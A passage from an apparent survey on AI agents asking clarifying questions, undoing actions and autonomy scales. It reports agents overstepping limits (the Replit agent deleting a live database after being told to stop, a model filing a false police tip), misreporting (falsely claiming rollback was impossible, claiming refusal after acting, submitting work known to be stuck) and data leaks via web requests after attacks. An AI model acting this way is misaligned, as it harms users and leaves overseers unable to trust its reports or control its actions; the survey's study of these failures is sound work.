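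This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A worse model keeps more options and asks for help more often. In kitchen tasks with the same target, the system needed help in 67 percent of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86 percent with GPT-3.5. In a food-sorting task with a target of 75 percent, the robot planned correctly in 76 percent of trials, compared with 41 percent without help. But it asked for help at least once in 92 percent of trials.

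The distribution assumption is hard to meet outside a laboratory. A cutoff set on one team's branches may fail for another team that names its branches differently. KnowNo also relies on people answering correctly, an accurate scene description and the robot carrying out the step it chose.

The guarantee covers the average over all situations, so an agent could meet its target while doing badly on the most ambiguous requests. It also treats every error equally, whether the robot misplaces a toy or ruins a microwave. Actions that could do serious damage would need a much stricter target. An error rate of one in 200 requires at least 199 examples. With fewer, the method keeps every option, so the agent always asks.

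### Whether agents notice what is missing

Vague requests are common, and *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents handle them. The researchers had GPT-4o shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, cutting details such as error messages. A simulated user with the full text could answer questions. Every model solved significantly more of the shortened issues when required to ask than when it did not ask, and with asking required, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its success rate on the full issues.

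Most models rarely asked questions when the choice was left to them. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a full or a shortened issue and recorded whether they asked anything in the first three turns. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told only that it could ask if something was unclear, it asked nothing about 44 percent of the shortened issues. When it was told that asking was critical to success, that figure fell to 18 percent, and it asked about only 3 percent of the full issues. With the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked about 36 percent of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instruction.

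The models Pu and colleagues tested varied just as much. On incomplete versions of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81 percent of attempts, and the ability to ask raised its success rate from 69 to 91 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent of attempts and gained nothing, though it already solved 79 percent without asking. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

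*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses gaps that are harder to notice. Each of its 300 tasks, half database queries and half software issues, has three to five gaps, most of which emerge only as the agent works. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't define "quick". The agent can ask a simulated person, who answers a question only if it is about one of the gaps. The table gives each model's success rate when it had all the information and when it had to ask, again with three attempts.

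| Model | Database queries solved | Gaps found | Software issues solved | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% → 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% → 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% → 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% → 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% → 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% → 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% → 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% → 9.4% | 34.6% |

Success fell so steeply partly because an agent must fill every gap to pass. An agent with a 60 percent chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only 13 percent of the time. The share of gaps found is a better measure of how well the agents asked questions, and every model found less than 40 percent of the gaps in the software issues.

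Agents that noticed a gap didn't always ask about it either. In 45 percent of the runs where Claude Opus 4.6 failed to do what the task required, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Training can improve how agents ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted missing information, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of missing information it identified. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions about software, and vice versa, although each test used only 30 tasks.

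Newer models still rarely ask questions, and the questions they do ask are often poor. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unstated. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent, while no other model asked in more than 5 percent. Only 24 percent of all questions concerned a requirement the user had left out, and more than half were about something the user had already said.

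### Questions that could change the decision

A question can be about something missing and still be a waste of time. Tang and colleagues measured this with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff, where an optimisation program can calculate the value of each missing fact. They define that value as

Δ = minₓ max{ℓ(*x*, without the fact), ℓ(*x*, with the fact)}

Here *x* is a plan, and ℓ is how far it falls short of the best possible plan, from 0 for no shortfall to 1 for a plan that nobody can carry out. Δ is the loss the agent risks with its safest plan when it doesn't know whether the fact holds. If Δ is 0, one plan is best whether or not the fact holds, so the answer can't improve the decision.

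In one task, the agent plans a blend of sweets using outdated ingredient prices. Asking about the new price of glucose syrup is useless because it cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 without changing the blend, whereas the new price of maltose does change it. Many of the facts that mattered were paired with a similar-sounding fact that had no effect on the plan, and an agent that understood its problem would ask only about the facts that mattered.

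The agents barely distinguished the facts that mattered from their twins. Before submitting a first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the twins. On most of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned only 37 percent of the facts that mattered. Its first plan was unworkable in 58 percent of all the tasks, and the other models did worse. When given every fact at the start, the models produced unworkable first plans in 5 to 28 percent of tasks.

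The simulated user in this test refused to answer broad questions such as "any other constraints?" A real dispatcher would probably answer, so the test may make asking look harder than it is. But in 79 sessions with human participants, 43 percent of replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7 percent of those from an ordinary simulated user. Tang and colleagues adjusted their simulated user to match the human participants, but the other experiments here may overstate how much agents gain by asking.

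An agent can also screen its questions before it asks them. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method for code generation that drafts many questions and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. The method then chooses among them within a fixed budget, taking earlier answers into account, and stops when no useful question remains.

### The case against asking often

Every question interrupts someone, and the work may stop until they reply. Pu and colleagues add that too many questions erode the user's trust. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people liked a web-browsing agent's questions, but predicts that asking them about every decision, such as whether to trust a source, would overburden them.

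Extra questions also bring diminishing returns. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different notes about how busy the user was and when to ask, and ran it 300 times on incomplete tasks with each note. When told to interrupt a busy executive only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure, the model asked 124 questions, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 16.7 percentage points. When told not to guess because the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The additional 142 questions added 8.9 points, about half as much per question.

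**Batching** questions reduces interruptions. In *AM-Bench* (2026), an agent given an incomplete request to filter bank transactions sent a single message asking which company to search for, where to save the results and what format to use. But people may answer only part of a long message. Human participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment gave about 1.4 facts per reply, and Pu and colleagues list combining several questions into one as a common fault. Numbering the questions and stating a default for each would make a partial reply less of a problem.

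**Asking early** avoids work that the answer would invalidate. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks and supplied it at points set relative to the number of actions the agent needed when the request was complete. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. MCP-Atlas tests agents on short tasks with many different tools.

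| When the information arrived | MCP-Atlas, missing goal | MCP-Atlas, missing data source | SWE-Bench Pro, missing goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal late was no better than never learning it. On SWE-Bench Pro, even the latest answers helped a lot, and on a third set, of longer office tasks, the timing hardly mattered. The paper's results mostly contradict its abstract, which says that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Each column covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the smaller differences mean little.

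When Gulati and colleagues let models choose when to ask questions during those office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent can also ask too early, before it knows what is missing. When Trinh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 ask about database tasks without looking at the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61 to 11 percent. Looking first also avoids needless questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, which explored the code before asking, needed about four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, used six questions to learn about as much, and sometimes asked for details it could have found in the code. A sensible order is to clarify an unclear goal first, then explore without changing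 anything, and ask any remaining questions before the first edit.

**Proceeding on a stated assumption** lets the agent continue without waiting for an answer when it can undo the step. The user can correct the assumption later if they know about it. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies how agents handle missing information and distinguishes those that flag their assumptions from those that treat a guess as fact. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that others can question a person's decision to go ahead despite doubts, but an agent's decision to go ahead is usually invisible.

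Some agents act on ambiguous requests more often when the action can be undone, but few usually tell the user about the ambiguity. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests where the evidence left something unclear, such as which of two matching records the user meant. In one version of the test, making the action reversible led four of 13 agents to act 21 to 44 percentage points more often. In another, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the ambiguity in at most half of the runs where they acted. When the action was an irreversible cancellation, one Qwen model mentioned the other matching record in 63 percent of the runs where it acted, but only after it had made the cancellation.

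## Actions that can and cannot be undone

An agent can safely proceed on a stated assumption only if someone can still undo the step that depends on it. How reversible a step is depends on how much of the earlier state someone can restore, how much effort or money that takes, how long it stays possible, and whether other people have already acted on the result. If an agent deletes a branch from the server and a colleague has a current copy, the colleague can put it back in a minute. If the newest copy is a week old, the team loses a week's work. If another team has already started rewriting the missing feature, restoring the branch won't recover the time they spent.

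### Degrees of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have a complete record of the original state. Whoever acted must be able to restore it with the permissions they already hold and without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of changes might satisfy only the first condition.

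They sort tool calls into five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Listing the branches on a server |
| Restorable | The action meets all three conditions | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Creating a database table, which can leave a harmless trace after removal |
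| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who has access to a system |
| Irreversible | No action can recall the effect or make up for it | Publishing private information |

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software. They judged that 333 had no effect outside the agent. Of the other 203, they rated 115 irreversible. These are draft ratings made with AI assistance, not results from testing each tool.

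Reversibility is separate from severity, the harm to each person or system affected if nobody undoes the action, and from blast radius, the number of people, systems or records affected. Each can vary while the other two stay the same:

| What varies | One case | The other case | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The agent moves a student's only thesis draft to the recycle bin. | The agent deletes the draft permanently. | One person loses the same document if nobody restores it. |
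| Severity | The agent permanently deletes a student's temporary log file. | The agent permanently deletes the student's only thesis draft. | One person is affected, and nobody can restore the file. |
| Blast radius | The agent emails the wrong meeting time to one person. | The agent emails it to 5,000 people. | Nobody can unsend the email, and each recipient suffers the same inconvenience. |

A reversible action can still do serious harm before it is undone. Staff can restart a hospital's records system an hour after an agent shuts it down, but they can't undo the harm to patients who missed treatment in the meantime. Safin and Balta (2026) also point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that approval doesn't make an action easier to undo.

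### The value of waiting

Economists studied irreversible choices long before AI agents existed. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when its future value as wilderness is uncertain. Development is permanent, so only preservation leaves both options open. They showed that the prospect of learning more gives preservation extra value, even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

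Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and there is an opportunity to learn.

Suppose an agent is considering whether to delete an old branch. Deleting it gains 10 points by tidying up the shared code, but there is a 10 percent chance that someone needs the branch, in which case the deletion also loses 50 points. The agent can delete the branch now, or it can give a week's notice, which loses 1 point, and delete the branch only if nobody objects.

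Delete now: 10 − 0.10 × 50 = 5

Give notice first: 0.90 × 10 − 1 = 8

The agent gains 4 from what it learns during the week and loses 1 by waiting, so the net gain is 3. With these losses, giving notice is better whenever the chance that someone needs the branch is above 2.5 percent.

The calculation assumes that everyone who needs the branch sees the notice and objects. Some will miss it because they are on holiday, but giving notice is still the better choice as long as more than a quarter of those who need the branch would respond.

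If deletion is reversible, waiting loses its advantage. Suppose anyone who misses the branch can restore it before its absence does any harm, at a loss of 2. Deleting it now is then worth 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 2 = 8.8, slightly more than giving notice. Deleting now remains the better choice as long as the loss from restoring the branch is below 10. For the same reason, the threshold for acting without asking is lower when a mistake would do little harm.

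Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985) calls this independent learning in *Quasi-Option Value*. The assumption doesn't always hold for software. Nobody may know who uses an old server until it stops working, in which case waiting a week would reveal nothing. Engineers often switch the server off without erasing it and see who complains. This gives them information that only acting can provide, and they can switch the server back on.

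### Ways to make actions reversible

How reversible an action is depends partly on preparations made before it. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | A tool such as Git keeps every saved version of the files. | It misses files outside the project and changes nobody saved to it. |
| Snapshot | The system copies a whole disk or database before the agent starts. | Restoring the copy erases whatever other people did afterwards. |
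| Staging copy | The agent works on a copy, and its changes reach the real system only after a check. | The copy may differ from the real system. |
| Dry run | A command reports what it would change without changing it. | Conditions may change before the real run. |
| Delayed sending | The software holds a message for a set time so that the sender can cancel it. | Someone has to notice the mistake in time. |
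| Soft deletion | The software hides an item and erases it only after, say, 30 days. | Nobody may miss the item until the period has ended. |
| Compensating transaction | A second action offsets the first, as a refund offsets a payment. | Fees, delays and records of the first action may remain. |

Dry runs and staging copies let someone catch a mistake before it takes effect, but they can't undo it afterward. For example, an agent in a public office could save a case note as pending so that a caseworker can amend it. Reversing a submitted filing takes a formal cancellation or an appeal, according to Safin and Balta.

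In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for building undo into the software that runs an agent's actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check a proposed command. A user could therefore let the agent act and then review the outcome, provided the software could reverse the action or limit the damage. They accepted that some work, such as an audit report, may need a check of the process instead.

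Their system, GoEx, handles each kind of action differently:

- **Online services.** GoEx keeps a table that pairs actions with their reversals. If an action isn't in the table, a language model writes a reversal, and GoEx records whether it worked. The model could therefore be wrong once about each kind of action. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it. The details matter, since the reversal of sending one Slack message has to delete exactly that message.
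- **Databases.** GoEx can hold a change open until the user accepts it or rolls it back. This guarantees a clean reversal, but it slows the database and can make other users wait. Alternatively, the model writes a reversing command, which GoEx first tests on a small imitation of the database.
- **Files.** GoEx uses Git to save versions and confines the agent to one folder, because Git can't track changes outside it.

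For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEx limits what the agent can access. A user might let the agent read messages but not send them.

More recent systems prepare for failures that span several steps. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM (2025) writes a compensating action for each step when it builds a workflow, and runs those actions in reverse order if a later step fails. STRATUS (2026) has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of completed actions and reverts them when a repair makes matters worse. POLAR itself looks for a recovery sequence before the action runs, so that a reviewer deciding whether to approve the action can see how to undo it. It checks the sequence against the known parts of the current state, but doesn't simulate the full resulting state.

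### How well undo works

Recovery is easiest when the harness controls both the agent and everything the agent has changed. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this by making tools fail partway through a task. One recovery method returned the conversation and the tools to the start of the interrupted turn. After failures late in the task, one version of this method completed 27 of 30 goals and another completed 29. The version that completed 27 used about 20 percent less energy per completed goal than restarting the whole task.

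Recovery is much harder when the agent can't tell whether its action went through. In *UndoBench* (2026), some of an agent's changes went through but the confirmation never arrived. An agent that repeats such a request may pay an invoice twice, while one that moves on may leave it unpaid if the first request failed. A Gemini model recovered in 82 of 389 cases (21 percent) and GLM-5.2 in 81 of 370 (22 percent), which were 60 and 55 percentage points lower than their rates without the fault. The recovery rates are imprecise, with a plausible range of 3 to 44 percent for Gemini.

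One common remedy is to make requests idempotent, which means that repeating one has no further effect. A payment service can do this by giving each payment a unique number and ignoring duplicates. Recovery in UndoBench rose with this protection to 33 percent for both models, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The two studies used different tasks, so the gap between their recovery rates doesn't measure the effect of control alone. But *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives a reason to expect a gap. The harness can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point because the context is only data. It can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the outside world, and it can't recover the time and tokens already used. Rolling back the context alone can be dangerous, since an agent that no longer has a record of sending a payment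 may send it again.

*AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent's context and its environment to an earlier state, while keeping information from the abandoned attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets the agent request a rollback itself, for example when its actions repeat without progress or rest on an assumption it now considers wrong. The agent then returns to the earlier state with a note about what went wrong.

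Even a successful rollback can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi saved a copy of a file, let an agent edit it, and made a later edit on behalf of someone else. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit if the later one was in a separate paragraph. If both were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to fix.

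They also found that undoing an agent's action in Git or a database could erase someone else's later work. In Git, a standard command for undoing the latest commit, or saved set of changes, removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In the database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added to it later. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so a test that compared only those two states would have shown a perfect recovery. Checking for later changes before each undo prevented the loss, but someone then had to decide what to do about the agent's mistake.

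### Effects that outlast an undo

Disclosing information is the clearest case of an action that can't be undone. Deleting a public post doesn't make its readers forget it, and neither does restoring a backup. The harm can sometimes be limited. In the incident where an agent uploaded an engineer's access token, the company could cancel the token and issue a new one, but a leaked medical record can't be replaced this way.

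Researchers disagree about whether **sent messages** can be undone. Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of undo. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The second view is safer for an agent that can't tell whether anyone has read the message. Deletion does work if nobody has read it, which is why a short delay before sending is useful.

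**Spent money** may be refunded, but often not in full. An airline might refund a ticket minus a fee, and by then the traveller may have lost a cheaper seat on another flight. *Designing for Doubt* adds that an early irreversible step limits which corrections are possible later. If an agent books a non-refundable flight before checking the conference date, it can't fix a wrong date just by changing the plan.

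An agent can't judge whether a step is reversible by looking at it in isolation. Suppose a company has a database and one backup. Each can be recreated from the other, so deleting one is reversible, but deleting both loses the data. The danger is greatest when both are on the same server or the same account can delete both.

An agent that reads a private file and then fetches a web page can also leak private data, because the web address it requests can contain that data. Nobody can recall the data once it has left the company, even though reading the file changes nothing and fetching a page usually looks harmless.

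Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats every call that could send data out as irreversible once an agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and the researchers could link it to a specific action, the rule flagged all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that flagged only calls that write data caught 18. The difference came entirely from treating web requests as possible leaks. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the stricter rule would have paused the agent 1,904 times and the simpler one 1,895 times. Because these were replays of old runs, we don't know what the agents would have done after a pause.

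### The Replit database and the Philadelphia police tip

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent made by Replit, which provides online programming tools. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and the rollback restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

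Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the other incident. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip falsely claiming to have seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

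Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police in October. The police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Nobody had acted on it, so the police could disregard it. If a detective had questioned someone or called the victim's family because of the tip, deleting it would not have undone that.

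A mistake can be undone only if someone notices it in time. The Replit agent's mistake looked permanent but could be undone because the platform had kept an earlier version. Lemkin noticed his missing database almost immediately. In the case of the false tip, nobody who could have withdrawn it knew for ten weeks that it was false. It did little harm because a spam filter happened to stop it.

### Whether an agent can judge reversibility

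Lemkin's agent wrongly told him that he could not recover his data. That error was on the cautious side, but it could have led him to give up on the data. The opposite error could lead an agent to take an irreversible step, believing that someone could reverse it.

Researchers have not yet directly measured how often agents classify actions correctly, but several findings suggest that the judgment is difficult. Developers can label their MCP tools as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi converted those labels to their own five classes, 118 of 481 tools fell into a different class from the one in their registry. For 33 of those tools, the developer's label implied that the action was easier to undo than the registry class did. Some of the disagreement arises because the labels cannot mark an action as compensable.

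Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, and rated 148. Only 75 of the ratings matched the registry's, and 67 were stricter. This was not an independent check, and neither set of ratings is necessarily right. The AI system rated one browser search tool as having no effect because it missed an option that saves the results to a file.

A tool's name may not be enough to judge whether its effects can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and tried to get the text back by reopening it. Chromium and Firefox restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored one in a rich-text editor. An agent therefore can't tell from a tool name like "close tab" whether using the tool will lose someone's work.

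Agents can also fail to notice when a less obvious action removes an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with puzzles in which the agent could read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Anything it had read became fixed, so reading the wrong record could make the necessary change impossible. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-4o-mini read the wrong record in a quarter to three quarters of attempts, while DeepSeek Flash rarely did.

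A single reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes by the two Claude models and GPT-6 Luna, and a reminder on every record prevented most of them. Nothing helped GPT-4o-mini. The other three models could apparently work out the consequence but didn't do so reliably without a reminder. The time travel test is artificial, but reading can be irreversible in ordinary work too. For example, an analyst who has seen a trial's results can no longer choose a method without knowing which answer it will give.

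*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* showed, in tests of ambiguous requests, that reversibility affects what some agents do. But an agent's account of its actions may be wrong. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused, so a user who believed them would have no reason to look for damage.

It is therefore safer for the harness to keep the record of which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier treats unrecognised calls as irreversible. It counts an edit as restorable from a saved copy only after the harness confirms that the copy exists. In their file tests, the harness held back the edit when it could not save a copy.

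## Scales for describing how much autonomy an agent has

An autonomy level specifies how decisions are divided between an agent and the people responsible for it. An agent can have more autonomy for one action than for another, as when a harness lets it list branches freely but holds back every deletion. Researchers have proposed many autonomy scales, and the same agent can rate differently on them because they measure different things.

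### Ten levels for a single step

The best-known scale comes from research on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a human operator and a computer could share control of a vehicle's sensors and mechanical arms. Sheridan and Verplank thought engineers did not yet know how to build a fully autonomous machine for this work, so they described arrangements in which the computer did only part of it. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces a condensed version of the levels. The right-hand column adds an invented example.

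| Level | What the computer does | Cleaning up old branches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The user finds and deletes the branches by hand. |
| 2 | Offers every option | The agent lists all the branches. |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It picks out 20 that look old. |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends deleting 14 of them. |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It deletes the 14 after the user says yes. |
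| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It deletes them in ten minutes unless the user objects. |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | It deletes them and reports what it did. |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It deletes them and answers any questions. |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It deletes them and may or may not mention it. |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It deletes them whatever the user wants. |

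A single level of autonomy can't describe a system that handles some parts of a job alone and leaves others to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore assigns a separate level to each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting.

For example, an agent might be allowed to search a company's email freely but not to send any. When a user asks it to deal with a late delivery, it searches old messages and works out which orders are late without asking anyone, so its level is high for gathering and analyzing information. It drafts one reply, which is level 4 for deciding. The user sends the reply, so acting is at level 1. If the company later lets the agent send messages that the user has approved, acting rises to level 5 and the levels for the other three functions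 stay the same.

The boundaries between functions are less clear for an agent that uses the web, because fetching a page can leak information as well as gather it. A high level of autonomy for gathering information is safe only if the harness also controls where requests can go.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It names its five levels after the user's role.

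| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | When the agent must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: operator | The user | The user, with the agent doing small pieces on request | After each request, and before carrying out anything it has suggested itself |
| L2: collaborator | Both; either can change the plan | Both, often in parallel | When the user takes over its work, or when it needs the user to resolve a problem |
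| L3: consultant | The agent, which revises the plan after the user comments | The agent | To ask for preferences, expert advice or missing information |
| L4: approver | The agent, which shows the plan but doesn't ask for comments | The agent | Before consequential actions, and when it meets a problem it can't resolve |
| L5: observer | The agent | The agent | Only if the user switches it off |

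The paper illustrates the levels with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At L1, the user decides what to read and the agent summarises it. At L2, the agent tells the user that it can't open an article behind a paywall, and the user decides whether to get access. When formatting the report, an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks only for a yes or no. An L5 agent produces the whole report, and the user can watch its activity log but can't redirect the agent.

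Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose any of these levels for the same model with the same tools. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent can have high autonomy on a simple, well-defined job. Capability still affects which level is sensible, but a developer doesn't have to stop requiring the user's approval just because an agent scores better on a benchmark.

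### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that it behaves at a particular level and no higher. The body would run private tests before issuing the certificate.

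A certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment. If the developer gave the agent a new tool for changing databases, for example, the certificate would need renewing, though a small change might get a quicker review. Other developers could use the certificates to predict how agents would work together. A group of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of only L5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer or audit it.

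Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by running it on test tasks with a user available to help. In the first round the user gives no help, and the agent counts as L5 if it reaches a set success rate. If it falls short, the user adds approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate.

This test partly measures capability, which weakens the distinction the certificates are meant to draw between capability and autonomy. An unreliable agent designed never to consult anyone would fail the first round and so not receive L5, even though no user could correct it once it was deployed. A certifier would also have to check what the agent does when it could finish alone but its design requires it to stop.

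### Separating autonomy from agency

An agent's autonomy is separate from what it can affect. Feng and colleagues define "agency" as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and note that restricting an agent's tools reduces its agency. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision.

Safin and Balta, who study agents in public administration, define a second five-level scale for agency. At L1 the model only reasons about text it is given. At L2 it can use safe local tools, such as code in a sandbox, and at L3 it can read outside sources without changing them. At L4 it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as writing drafts, and at L5 it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as sending payments or updating official records.

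They adapt their autonomy scale from Feng and colleagues. In an emergency, their L5 observer can intervene in the agent's work, whereas the original L5 observer can only shut the agent down.

Developers can set autonomy and agency separately, but Safin and Balta argue that a sensible choice of one depends on the other. An agent with more autonomy has fewer people correcting its mistakes, so it should have less agency. They consider two opposite combinations workable. One agent can update official records, but only when a person triggers each step. The other continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings for staff, but cannot change official records. An agent that files contracts by itself, with high autonomy and high agency, is the hardest to justify. Safin and Balta sketch this relationship without data on how quickly the acceptable level of agency falls as autonomy rises.

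### Separating capability from permission

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scheme for ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. The scheme gives every system one level for what it can do and another for what the organisation allows it to do.

| | What the system can do (C) | What the organisation allows (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or return a result when called | People do the work and call the system for small tasks |
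| 2 | Reason and advise | The system recommends, and people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that people define | The system acts under supervision; its actions need approval, a way to reverse them, or other safeguards |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | People set goals and limits but don't approve individual actions |
| 5 | Run an operation over long periods and adapt | People set policies, and the system makes the decisions within them |

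The capability level sets the maximum autonomy. The organisation then considers whether the risk is acceptable and can allow less autonomy. If the risk is too high even at A1, the application needs a redesign.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One finds gaps in drilling data, diagnoses the cause and starts jobs to fill them. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 but allow it only A3, because an unsupervised job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3, but the company allows only A2, since people can't easily verify its conclusions and equipment installed in a well is hard to replace. Zheng and colleagues use these cases to show how to apply the scheme, but leave evaluating it, including how much assessors' ratings vary, to future work.

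Johnson and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2011, between self-sufficiency and self-directedness. A robot vacuum cleaner is self-sufficient because it can clean a room without help. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, and NASA's engineers gave the Mars rover little of it.

### One agent, seven answers

Two papers opposing full autonomy use their own scales. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. The model then gains control over which branch of the program runs, how it uses a tool, and whether it continues to another step. At the highest level, it creates and runs new code. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels: achieving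 set objectives, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing new objectives independently.

The next table places the branch-deletion agent from Anthropic's incident log on each scale. Anthropic does not describe the agent's settings, so the placements assume that nobody approved the command and that the user could have interrupted the agent.

| Scale | What it measures | Where the agent falls |
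|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who decides and acts in one step | 7 or higher, depending on what it told the user afterwards |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | The same, for each function | High for gathering, analysis, deciding and acting |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | L4 by design, but it did not stop before a consequential action |
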